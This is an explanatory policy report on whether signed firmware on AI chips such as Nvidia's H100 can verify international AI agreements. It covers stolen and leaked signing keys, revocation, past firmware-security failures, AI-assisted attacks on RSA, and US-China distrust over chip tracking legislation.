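Microsoft took four years after the Nvidia leak to end its default trust in cross-signed drivers, even though its customers had no reason to resist. Windows users want to block malware, and most PCs install updates automatically. A host evading an agreement, however, benefits from the stolen key. It controls the building and the power supply, and it can keep its chips offline and refuse any update that revokes the key.

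Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this problem. They note that key revocation is a common feature of cryptographic systems, so a stolen key need not create a permanent weakness. That is true of some of the four keys, but it depends on whether the verifier or the chip checks the signature:

| Stolen key | Who checks its signatures | What revocation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's firmware key | The chip | A replacement key that the chip already accepts, and a host that lets the chip make the change |
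| Regulator's licence key | The chip | New firmware from the vendor containing a new regulator's key, and a host that installs it |
| A chip's device key | The verifier | An entry on a list of revoked certificates |
| Key for the reference list | The verifier | A decision to reject lists signed with that key |

A verifier can act on the last two by itself. If it learns that someone has copied a chip's device key, it can ignore all further reports attributed to that chip. Nvidia already runs a service for checking whether it has revoked the certificates behind a reference list. To avoid depending on Nvidia, a verifier could keep its own list of revoked certificates.

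Firmware and licence keys are harder to revoke because the change has to reach every chip. Vendors usually handle this with fuses. For example, a chip might accept any of four firmware keys and have one revocation fuse for each. If someone steals the first key, the vendor signs new firmware with the second. When the chip runs this firmware, it burns the first fuse, and from then on it rejects everything signed with the first key. The host can't reverse this, so it only has to load the new firmware once for the revocation to be permanent.

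But the host does have to cooperate once for the key to be revoked. It supplies much of an H100's firmware each time the chip starts, so it could keep supplying the old version. It might also interfere with burning the fuses. Petrie notes that antifuses, a similar kind of one-time memory, need a high voltage from outside the memory, which an attacker may be able to cut off. Raising the version counter requires the same cooperation and does less, because a thief can put any version number on forged firmware.

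A verifier would therefore want proof that each chip had burned the fuse. Nvidia's signed measurements cover fuses, according to the forum reply, so an H100 may already be able to provide this proof. But the reply doesn't specify which fuses, and the proof would be unreliable if forged firmware could influence the report.

CNAS proposes that future chips include a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date, so users would have to install a repaired version. An offline chip can't detect that a newer version exists, so the module would probably need to require something that expires, such as an operating licence. The module would also have to reject firmware signed with the stolen key. Otherwise, the host could replace the module's checks along with the rest of the firmware.

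### If the stolen key is the root

Many vendors keep a root key locked away and use it only to approve the working keys that sign each release. If someone steals a working key, the vendor can use the root key to approve a replacement. But a thief with the root key can approve new working keys as fast as the vendor revokes them.

The chip would then need a second root key, which the vendor must have planned for at the factory. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for secure computing on small devices outside data centres, describes the same problem for the secret on which a device's own keys depend. Revocation is infeasible if the secret is in fuses and the designer left no spares. If the secret is in battery-powered memory, the service that originally supplied it can erase it and write a new one. Such memory would help an honest owner recover from a theft, but it would also let a host that controlled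 the rewriting choose its own root.

Petrie's 2025 design puts the regulator's public key in the chip's wiring rather than in fuses, so nobody can replace it, including a vendor under pressure from its government. But if someone steals the matching private key, the chip will accept forged licences for the rest of its working life, unless the designers wired in a second key and a way to switch off the first.

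The remaining option would be to stop relying on the affected chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their figure is for flaws in a chip's hardware, but a stolen root key with no spare would leave a verifier with much the same choice. The verifier could pay for new chips, or keep the old ones and check them another way, such as with separate devices that monitor their network traffic.

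### When a host refuses

A verifier can treat a host's refusal to update its firmware as evidence of a violation, so it doesn't need the power to force the update. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a state which won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and an agreement on AI could make the refusal itself a violation. O'Gara and colleagues apply similar reasoning to location checks, where the regulator can assume that a chip is in a forbidden location if it answers too slowly to rule that out.

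Suppose a host has declared 100,000 chips, and the agreement gives it 30 days to revoke a stolen key. By the deadline, the verifier has proof that 98,500 chips have burned the fuse that revokes the key. The host says the other 1,500 are broken. Some probably are, since chips fail, and the verifier can ask to see them. Producing 1,500 dead chips would account for the gap, but if the host turns the inspectors away, the other parties have a reason to respond before they know what the missing chips were doing.

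This gives the verifier most leverage over a host that wants to look compliant. Such a host is a covert adversary, in a classification that O'Gara and colleagues take from CNAS, and will spend a lot on cheating but wants to avoid being caught. An open adversary doesn't mind if others find out, so a state that had decided to leave the agreement could announce that it was keeping the old firmware, and the verifier would learn nothing new. Ansari argues that verification hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspections do. That standard helps only if the other parties are prepared to act on the evidence.

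A verifier also can't ask for reports from chips it doesn't know about, such as smuggled chips or chips that a state didn't declare. Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that have no internet connection and are physically shielded, so he prefers licences that expire. A hidden chip with genuine licensing firmware would eventually stop by itself, but one with forged firmware would keep running.

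A stolen firmware key is most useful on undeclared chips, where attestation can't expose its use. CNAS says on-chip controls would need some way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where necessary. Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden data centres through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. None of these methods depends on the firmware key, so they would still work after a theft.

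The vendor might not know that its key had been stolen and needed to be revoked. Researchers found the misuse of Nvidia's Windows certificates within days because the signed malware ended up on a public website. A host would use forged firmware only on its own chips in its own buildings, and would have no reason to let anyone else see a copy. It could leave genuine firmware on every chip it had declared, so those chips would pass attestation.

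## How have other vendor keys and signature checks failed?

At least six hardware companies besides Nvidia have lost control of signing keys since 2010. Three of them lost firmware keys that nobody can replace on machines already sold. Signature checks have also failed without any theft, because the check was flawed or because the vendor signed something it shouldn't have.

### The keys behind Stuxnet

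Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It got into the core of Windows using drivers with valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility.

An antivirus company in Belarus reported the Stuxnet worm on 17 June 2010, according to a timeline from the University of Texas. VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day a researcher at ESET (2010), another antivirus company, reported a new Stuxnet driver, this time signed with JMicron's certificate. VeriSign soon revoked that certificate too. But Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* said that the drivers would still load without any warning, and that revocation only stopped the attackers from signing more of them. Genuine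 Realtek and JMicron drivers also kept working, and both companies received new certificates, so replacing the keys caused them little trouble.

Expiry gave little protection, as with Nvidia's certificates. eWeek's *Malware Stealing Digital Certificates Raises Security Concerns* reports that Realtek's certificate expired in June, the month before VeriSign revoked it. JMicron's was not due to expire until July 2012.

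It was never clear how the attackers got the keys. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so Securelist suspected an insider, though it also thought a Trojan that steals credentials was possible. The security company F-Secure wondered whether someone had physically broken in.

The earliest known malware with a genuine publisher's signature dates from 2003, before Stuxnet, according to *Stuxnet-style code signing is more widespread than anyone thought*. But Stuxnet is the case here that most resembles the threat to an AI agreement. The attackers probably had a state's resources, used other companies' keys to sabotage a rival's nuclear programme, and hid their code from the people operating the equipment. When the certificates were revoked, experts believed the worm had already been circulating for more than a year.

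### Firmware keys that nobody can replace

Windows doesn't tie a publisher to one key forever, but PC firmware sometimes does. Intel designed a feature called Boot Guard to stop a PC from running firmware that didn't come from its manufacturer. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, describe how it works:

1. Before the PC's firmware starts, the processor runs a small module that Intel has signed.
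2. The module checks a short file called the key manifest. The hash for this check is in the machine's fuses.
3. The key manifest vouches for a second file, the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest vouches for the first block of the firmware.

Intel signs the module, but PC manufacturers hold the private keys for the two manifests, and several have had their keys leaked or stolen. In 2022 about 6 gigabytes of material from LC/FC, which builds laptops for Lenovo, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, including firmware source code, debugging tools and private keys. In 2023 the ransomware group Money Message broke into the PC maker MSI and took 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and keys.

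A third leak, from the laptop maker Clevo, apparently didn't require hacking. In March 2025 someone told Binarly, the firmware-security company where Matrosov and Pagani work, about a firmware update package that contained the private keys and the user manuals.

| Leak | Private keys | Where Binarly found them in use | Can the vendor replace them on machines already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, 2022 | Boot Guard | Devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel | No |
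| MSI, 2023 | Boot Guard | More than 100 MSI products | No |
| MSI, 2023 | Signing keys for firmware images | About 60 MSI products | Perhaps, if an update can change the matching public key |
| MSI, 2023 | A key for unlocking Intel's debugging features | Devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies | Unclear |
| Clevo, 2025 | Boot Guard | 11 firmware packages, 8 of them for Gigabyte laptops | No |

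The "no" answers all have the same cause. The hash of the manufacturer's key is stored in fuses, so the manufacturer can switch to a new key for new PCs but not for those already sold. Anyone with the leaked key can keep signing firmware that the old machines will accept for as long as those machines exist. Installing that firmware still takes physical access or a deep compromise of the machine. That may be difficult for a criminal attacking someone else's laptop, but it wouldn't be for a host that owns the chips.

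A key that leaked from MSI also worked on devices from HP and Lenovo (see the table's third column), whose customers had no reason to care how well MSI protected its network. A verifier would therefore need to know about every company with a copy of a firmware key, including suppliers and contract manufacturers. Matrosov and Pagani also found that some companies stored private keys unencrypted or protected them with easily guessed passwords.

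Reassuringly, their list doesn't include the key Intel uses to sign the module in step 1 or the key AMD uses to sign the low-level code in its processors. Those keys are more like Nvidia's firmware key than a laptop maker's keys are, because a chip designer holds them and they work on every chip of a given type. PC manufacturers may be worse at guarding keys than chip designers.

### Keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST"

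In 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, a security failure in which many manufacturers sold products that still used test platform keys. On most PCs, Secure Boot depends on the platform key, whose owner can change the lists of software that the PC will trust or block at start-up. AMI, which writes firmware for PC makers, had supplied the test keys for product development. Their certificates were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", and manufacturers should have replaced them before selling any products.

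Unrelated manufacturers depended on the same AMI key, which would have been poor practice even if AMI had kept the private keys secret. One of the private keys leaked in January 2023, when someone published firmware code from the hardware maker AAeon on GitHub with the key among the files. The files stayed there until June, when AMI sent GitHub a copyright complaint.

Binarly searched 80,000 firmware images from every major PC vendor, covering more than ten years, for test keys of this kind. It found them in 10% of the images, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. It found 22 different keys, one of which appeared in 483 products, in firmware released between January 2015 and March 2024. When Binarly let the public upload firmware for checking, 1,258 of 12,662 images had untrusted keys, also about 10%. Binarly sells firmware-scanning tools and benefits from alarming results,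 but anyone can check its findings by reading the name on the certificate.

PKfail was easier to fix than the Boot Guard leaks. A PC stores its platform key in rewritable memory, so the manufacturer can supply a new key in an update, and the owner only has to install it. As of their 2025 talk, Matrosov and Pagani had not found the problem in any firmware released that year.

Supermicro, which makes many of the servers that hold AI chips, signed parts of its baseboard management controller firmware with a test key. This controller is a small separate computer, found in most servers, that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. The key hasn't leaked as far as anyone knows, but the security firm Binarly reported the problem in 2024 and found that the latest firmware still had it the following year.

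### Flaws in the check itself

Nvidia's security researchers discovered a more serious flaw in the same controllers, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. The update file listed the regions that the signature check should cover, and an attacker could alter the file so that the check covered only genuine parts. Supermicro tightened the check, but in September 2025 Binarly announced that it had found a way around the fix. Neither attack required Supermicro's private key.

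EntrySign, a subtler flaw in AMD's processors, became public in February 2025. It affected microcode, the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD signs microcode updates, and the matching public key arrives with the update, as it does on an H100. The processors checked that key by comparing a short fingerprint of it with a stored value.

AMD calculated the public key's fingerprint with a function that is secure only if it uses a secret number. AMD used an example number printed in a US government standard, and kept using it from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. Anyone who knew the number could create a different public key with the same fingerprint and use the matching private key to sign whatever they liked. Google's researchers demonstrated the flaw by changing the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always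 returned 4. According to Matrosov and Pagani, such changes are very difficult to detect.

AMD could fix this flaw with an update that changed how the processor calculated the fingerprint. It distributed the update through computer makers, and customers of its confidential-computing service could use attestation to confirm that a cloud company had installed it. If the flawed calculation had been in read-only memory, AMD would have had to wait for customers to replace their processors.

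The EntrySign flaw was present in several generations of AMD chips before anyone outside the company reported it. A verifier who inspected AMD's key storage in 2023 and found no problems would still have been relying on a broken signature check.

### Valid signatures on the wrong code

Vendors sometimes sign dangerous code themselves. In 2025 Binarly found a Microsoft-signed program on VirusTotal that could bypass Secure Boot. According to Matrosov and Pagani, almost every PC trusted the Microsoft certificate used to sign it. The program wasn't malware, but an attacker could copy it to a new machine and exploit its flaw.

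Secure Boot has a list of forbidden programs, but every copy of it must be kept up to date. In July 2024 Microsoft added several programs to its list because of an earlier bypass, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body that publishes the common list, didn't include them. For about six months, machines that got their list from the Forum kept accepting programs that were already blocked for Microsoft's customers.

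An AI agreement would have a similar problem if more than one organisation published lists of acceptable firmware. The same firmware version could then be forbidden in one country's data centres and permitted in another's, and it might be months before anyone noticed.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The mining limit that Lapsus$ wanted removed is the closest precedent for governance firmware. Nvidia introduced it in February 2021 on the RTX 3060, a gaming card. The driver checked for signs of Ethereum mining, then the most profitable kind of cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards, and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that miners couldn't remove the limit by altering only the driver, the chip or the card's firmware, because the three authenticated each other.

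The next month, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit in some configurations by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that contained code meant for internal development. No one had to forge anything, because Nvidia had built and released the driver itself. The company quickly withdrew it from its website, but miners had already saved copies and could keep using them.

In May 2021 Nvidia began selling RTX 3060 cards that needed a newer driver with a revised limit, so driver 470.05 did not work on them. The change did not affect cards that people already owned. Petrie later warned that a single faulty release could be exploitable for years on existing chips. This had already happened with the RTX 3060, although in that case the fault was in the driver.

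Nvidia extended the limit to most of its other new gaming cards that spring, under the name Lite Hash Rate. By the autumn, some mining programs could recover about 70% of a card's full speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining, released software that reached full speed on most of the limited cards, and a rival program, NBMiner, soon did the same. Lapsus$ had leaked source code for Nvidia's drivers a few months earlier, but there is no public evidence that the leak helped. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

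Nvidia's mining limit lasted about 15 months against hobbyists and small companies who wanted to earn money from their cards. As far as is known, none of them had Nvidia's firmware key. They ran ordinary programs that mined in ways the limit didn't recognise.

Petrie's licences would avoid that weakness, since they only count clock cycles. A rule against large training runs, for example, would have the same weakness, and engineers at an AI company would be at least as good as miners at disguising their work. But Nvidia had only a commercial reason to maintain the limit and could tolerate failure. It might try harder if a treaty depended on the result.

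### Could someone break the mathematics?

So far, no failure has involved breaking the signature scheme itself. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two attacks on RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a length that modern systems have mostly abandoned. Its AI agents found the attacks, guided by human cryptographers.

One result concerns forged signatures, which the toy key from earlier, with public numbers 33 and 3 and private number 7, can illustrate. Suppose an attacker wants the vendor's signature on 14, which the vendor's signing device would not sign. The attacker has the device sign 2 and 7, which look harmless, and receives 29 and 28. Multiplying these gives 812, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. That remainder is the vendor's signature on 14, and the attacker has obtained it without learning the private key.

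Real systems use padding to prevent this shortcut. Before signing, they add fixed data to the hash to fill a block of a set size, and multiplying two properly padded blocks almost never produces another properly padded block. Experts knew that padding made forgery harder, but not by how much if the attacker could choose what the device signed. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, the protection depends on how much of the block the attacker controls, and padding adds none if the attacker controls about half or more.

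To test how much computation the attack required, DeepMind's agents repeated one that another group had carried out on a 1,024-bit key earlier in the year. That group had needed 1,380 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 1,380 years. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, pointed out that its method dated from 2007 and worked only on signatures without padding. The agents needed 391 core-years, or 3.5 times less, and finished the calculation in 3.2 days. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a report on a Russian security site, attributed most of the reduction to better code rather than new mathematics. Splitting the same key into its two factors would take 500,000 to a million core-years.

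The attack only works after the signing device has signed about 4 billion inputs chosen by the attacker. At 1,000 signatures a second this would take 46 days, and a vendor that signs firmware a few times a day should notice. The attack also fails if the device calculates the hash itself, because the attacker then can't choose the number that goes into the signature. DeepMind ran the attack against a simulated device.

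DeepMind estimates that another new method is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one for signatures on a short hash such as SHA-256, where the attacker controls only 32 bytes of the block. The figure is theoretical, and Antipov notes that nobody has yet run the method on keys of a realistic size.

DeepMind's other result reduces the work needed to break many keys at once. An attacker would do one large calculation that is useful for every 1,024-bit key, then a smaller one for each key. In Antipov's account, the large calculation takes about as much work as breaking a single key, and each smaller one takes about a thirtieth as much. Breaking 100 keys would then take roughly 1 + 100/30 ≈ 4.3 times the work of breaking one, instead of 100 times. (WATTBA describes the thirtyfold saving as a comparison with earlier methods for breaking keys in bulk, which would make it even larger.)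 These figures are also estimates. Someone who wanted only Nvidia's firmware key would gain little, since they would have to do the whole large calculation to break one key.

These results don't affect the documented check on an H100's firmware, which uses a 3,072-bit key. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. By the usual estimates for the best published method, a 3,072-bit number is more than a hundred trillion times harder to factor than a 1,024-bit one. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considered RSA-2048 out of reach for ordinary computers.

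In the longer term, a chip can outlive confidence in its signature scheme. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA at any of these lengths, so the US government is moving to newer schemes. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the government's new signature standard, and a related encryption standard. It isn't a practical break, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run.

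Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies responded that AI companies' recent discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

The National Security Agency that week told operators of national security systems to identify equipment they can't update, and warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. An H100 might fit that description, because its first signature check is in read-only memory. If that check supports only one signature scheme and someone breaks it, Nvidia can't add another,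 and anyone who can forge the signature could sign firmware just as a thief with the private key could.

### How often do keys fail?

These cases don't show how likely a firmware key is to leak, because companies that keep their keys safe don't make the news and nobody has published a count of them. To illustrate with invented totals, suppose the six companies that lost keys between 2010 and 2025 were among 100 that held comparable ones for all 15 years. That would be 6 losses in 1,500 company-years, or 0.4% a year, and a company would have about a 96% chance of keeping its keys safe for a decade. If there were only 20 such companies, the rate would be 2% a year and the chance would fall to about 82%.

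The count of losses is also too low by an unknown amount. These cases became public because a thief published the files, malware reached an antivirus company or a researcher went looking. None of these would be likely to expose a government that used a stolen firmware key only in its own data centres. Binarly could measure PKfail across 80,000 images because the test keys were visible in the firmware, but a stolen key looks the same as one that is still safe.

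The cases are better evidence of how a firmware key or its signature check might fail than of how likely failure is. A verifier could reasonably ask Nvidia which other companies hold its keys, whether any test keys work on chips it has sold, and whether outsiders have examined the code that checks signatures. Good answers would rule out some of the mistakes that MSI, AMI's customers and AMD made, but they wouldn't have stopped Nvidia from releasing driver 470.05, which it did while it controlled its keys.

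## Would rival states accept firmware signed by one American company?

Rival states would probably not accept firmware signed by one American company if the signature were their only assurance. Even if nobody stole a key, China would have to trust Nvidia to be truthful about what its firmware does, and trust the US government not to give the company secret orders. China has already accused Nvidia of building location tracking and a remote off switch into one of its chips. The United States can use Nvidia's firmware to enforce its own export rules without settling that dispute, because only American officials need to believe the results.

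### What each side would fear

An agreement between the United States and China would probably make each country both a host and a verifier. As a verifier, China would worry that American chips might run firmware that reports compliance whatever the chips are doing. The US government could order Nvidia to sign a version of the firmware that counts only half the clock cycles, and then install it in a few data centres. If Nvidia also added that version's hash to its reference list, the chips would pass attestation and their reports would look just like honest ones.

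As a host, China would worry that genuine firmware might count cycles exactly as agreed but also contain a few hidden instructions that halt the chip in a crisis or slightly corrupt its calculations. These instructions wouldn't need an internet connection, because the trigger could be a date or an unusual number in the data. Testing would be very unlikely to find them. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

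Governments sometimes demand a vendor's signature. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone by writing and signing software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would accept only software signed by Apple. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the order. The public knew about the dispute because Apple fought it openly. If a company complied with a secret national-security order, other countries might never find out.

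### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, with its performance reduced to meet US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had found that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report of the allegation.

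The regulator may have been thinking of proposed American rules. Earlier that year Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. But a chip with the parts needed for tracking doesn't necessarily report its location, and Foster's plan is not evidence that the H20 had an off switch.

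A reader commenting on Schneier's post quoted a press report in which Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was "skeptical" of the claim because the announcement gave so little detail. Other readers wondered how a shutdown command would reach a chip in a Chinese data centre that blocked outside connections. One suggested that the chip could require regular "stay alive" messages, but thought this would be far too obvious to hide. Petrie's offline licences work in much the same way, except that the owner knows about them from the start.

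No public evidence shows that the H20 has an off switch. But Nvidia would have trouble proving that it doesn't, because outsiders can't read most of the firmware and an update could add one later.

Despite its suspicion, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner. But buying a chip is less risky than accepting governance firmware. A Chinese company can keep its H200s in a building with no outside connection and refuse any update, whereas an agreement would require it to install the updates and let reports leave the building.

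### Nvidia's reply and the Clipper chip

Nvidia responded in August 2025 with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any of the three and argued against American proposals to require kill switches. The post called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argued that a secure system has several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut it down, whereas a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that customers couldn't remove. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

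It also pointed out that Nvidia's products are in MRI machines and air-traffic radar, where a malicious shutdown could be deadly. That is a good reason not to put kill switches in every Nvidia product, but an AI agreement could cover only the chips used in large AI data centres.

Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators listen in. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves could recover it.

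The best-known flaw in Clipper let its users escape surveillance. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, then make a call that investigators couldn't decrypt. Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning about hackers, but this flaw is at least as much a warning to verifiers, because it let the chip's owner defeat the control.

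Clipper's keys could also expose private conversations, while a regulator's licence key can't decrypt the data an AI chip is processing. The comparison is stronger on trust, because a foreign company had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, however carefully the government divided them. A Chinese data centre would have a similar objection to firmware signed only by Nvidia.

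### Does the argument apply to Nvidia's existing keys?

To some extent, Nvidia's firmware keys already give it the kind of central control that its post warns about. Anyone who could use those keys could sign a malicious update, even without a new law or a kill switch.

But the owner controls most of the installation process and could test an update on ten chips before installing it on 10,000. This would catch anything that stopped the chips immediately, though not a hidden function set to activate on a particular date.

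Expiring licences would make an attack easier. With Petrie's sample licence, which lasts about 6.6 days, a regulator that refused to issue more could stop a whole data centre within a week without installing anything. A hacker who disabled the regulator's signing system could do the same, unless the owner had spare licences. Nvidia is right that this would add a new danger. A meter that only reports a chip's use would add much less danger, since an attacker who took it over could falsify the figures or learn about the host's work but couldn't stop the chips by withholding a licence.

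The post objects to controls that can disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", and approves of optional software that the customer controls. Governance firmware would fall between these. A state would know about the function and consent to it by joining the agreement, but couldn't be allowed to turn it off afterwards, because the verifier would then have no protection against cheating.

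Disclosing the function makes it safer, because outside researchers can look for flaws and the host can prepare by keeping spare licences or putting essential services on chips that the agreement doesn't cover. A customer who discovered a secret function would have good reason to distrust everything else the vendor signed. However, a disclosed function still depends on the vendor's key. Even a host that has read the full description of a licence check can't tell whether the signed file contains anything else, unless its own experts can inspect the code and confirm that it produced that file.

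### The Chip Security Act

The American dispute over tracking has centred on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, advanced chips would need built-in location verification before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Chips that were already abroad and never changed hands would apparently be exempt.

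The bill's second stage is closer to governance firmware. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments would assess further measures, including protection against tampering and "workload verification" (checks on what a chip is computing). If the Commerce Secretary found any of these appropriate, the department could require them within another two years. If the bill became law in December 2026, those requirements could come by the end of 2029.

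Descriptions of the location check differ, perhaps because there have been several drafts. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspecting data centres, collecting statements from companies or having the chips respond to signals.

In the signal method, as Transformer describes it, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. The reply can't travel faster than light, so its timing limits how far away the chip can be. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, and light needs about 17 milliseconds for the round trip, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. A slower reply might just mean that the network was busy. The research group IAPS estimated that the firmware update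 might cost less than $1 million to roll out and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power consumption, so adding their location would require little change. This seems mostly right for a check based on a timed reply, which doesn't need a way to shut the chip down. But any new code could have a flaw, and the more intrusive measures in the bill's second stage would strengthen Nvidia's argument about kill switches.

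The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, named the act as one of three chip bills likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

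Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defence bill, presumably the same three as in July. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays attached.

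### What Nvidia has told Congress

Nvidia has been less clear in public about whether it could track its chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing but had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

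Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about this. Earlier, in October, the magazine had asked whether Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia avoided the question and replied that the known diversion of chips was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

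Foster is the only source for the private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. But his technical claim doesn't depend on his memory of those meetings, because researchers have already demonstrated the timed check on H100s, according to Transformer.

Nvidia has since become more open about the purpose of its software. On 30 November it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed the service "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He didn't mention the Chip Security Act or kill switches.

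Foster told the magazine that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. A system would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. A licence check is much closer than a location check to what China accused Nvidia of building, although the requirement would be public.

### Why export controls need less trust

The United States writes its own export rules, an American company signs the firmware, and American officials read the results. A cloud company in Malaysia can accept the firmware without believing it is harmless if it wants the chips enough to take the risk. If it refuses, Nvidia loses a sale. Transformer warns that enough refusals could help Chinese competitors such as Huawei, but lost sales wouldn't give American officials any more reason to doubt the reports from the remaining customers.

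A rival state can refuse to join an agreement, or leave it later, and it will want proof of what American data centres are doing as well. With some invented figures, the same report can be strong evidence for one government and weak evidence for another. In both cases, the officials start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the host is cheating, and an honest host always passes the check:

- American officials check Nvidia chips in Malaysia. They think a cheating company would pass only 5% of the time, because it would need to steal a key or break into the chips. After a clean report, the chance that the company is cheating falls to (0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7), or about 2%.
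- Chinese officials check Nvidia chips in the United States. They think a cheating US government would pass 80% of the time, because it could order Nvidia to help. After a clean report, the chance of cheating is still (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%.

China would have some reason to choose a high figure like 80%. Speaking about export rules, Huang told the senators that the US government sets policy and that "NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". The head of almost any large American company would say something similar, but that relationship between Nvidia and the US government would worry a Chinese verifier.

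Using the firmware for export controls first could make rival states even less willing to accept it. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) proposed both time-limited licences to stop smuggling and international cooperation on licensing AI chips. Using the licences against smuggling first would show that the technology worked at scale, but it would also mean asking China to rely on a system that American officials had been using to keep chips out of China.

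### Chinese chips have the same problem in reverse

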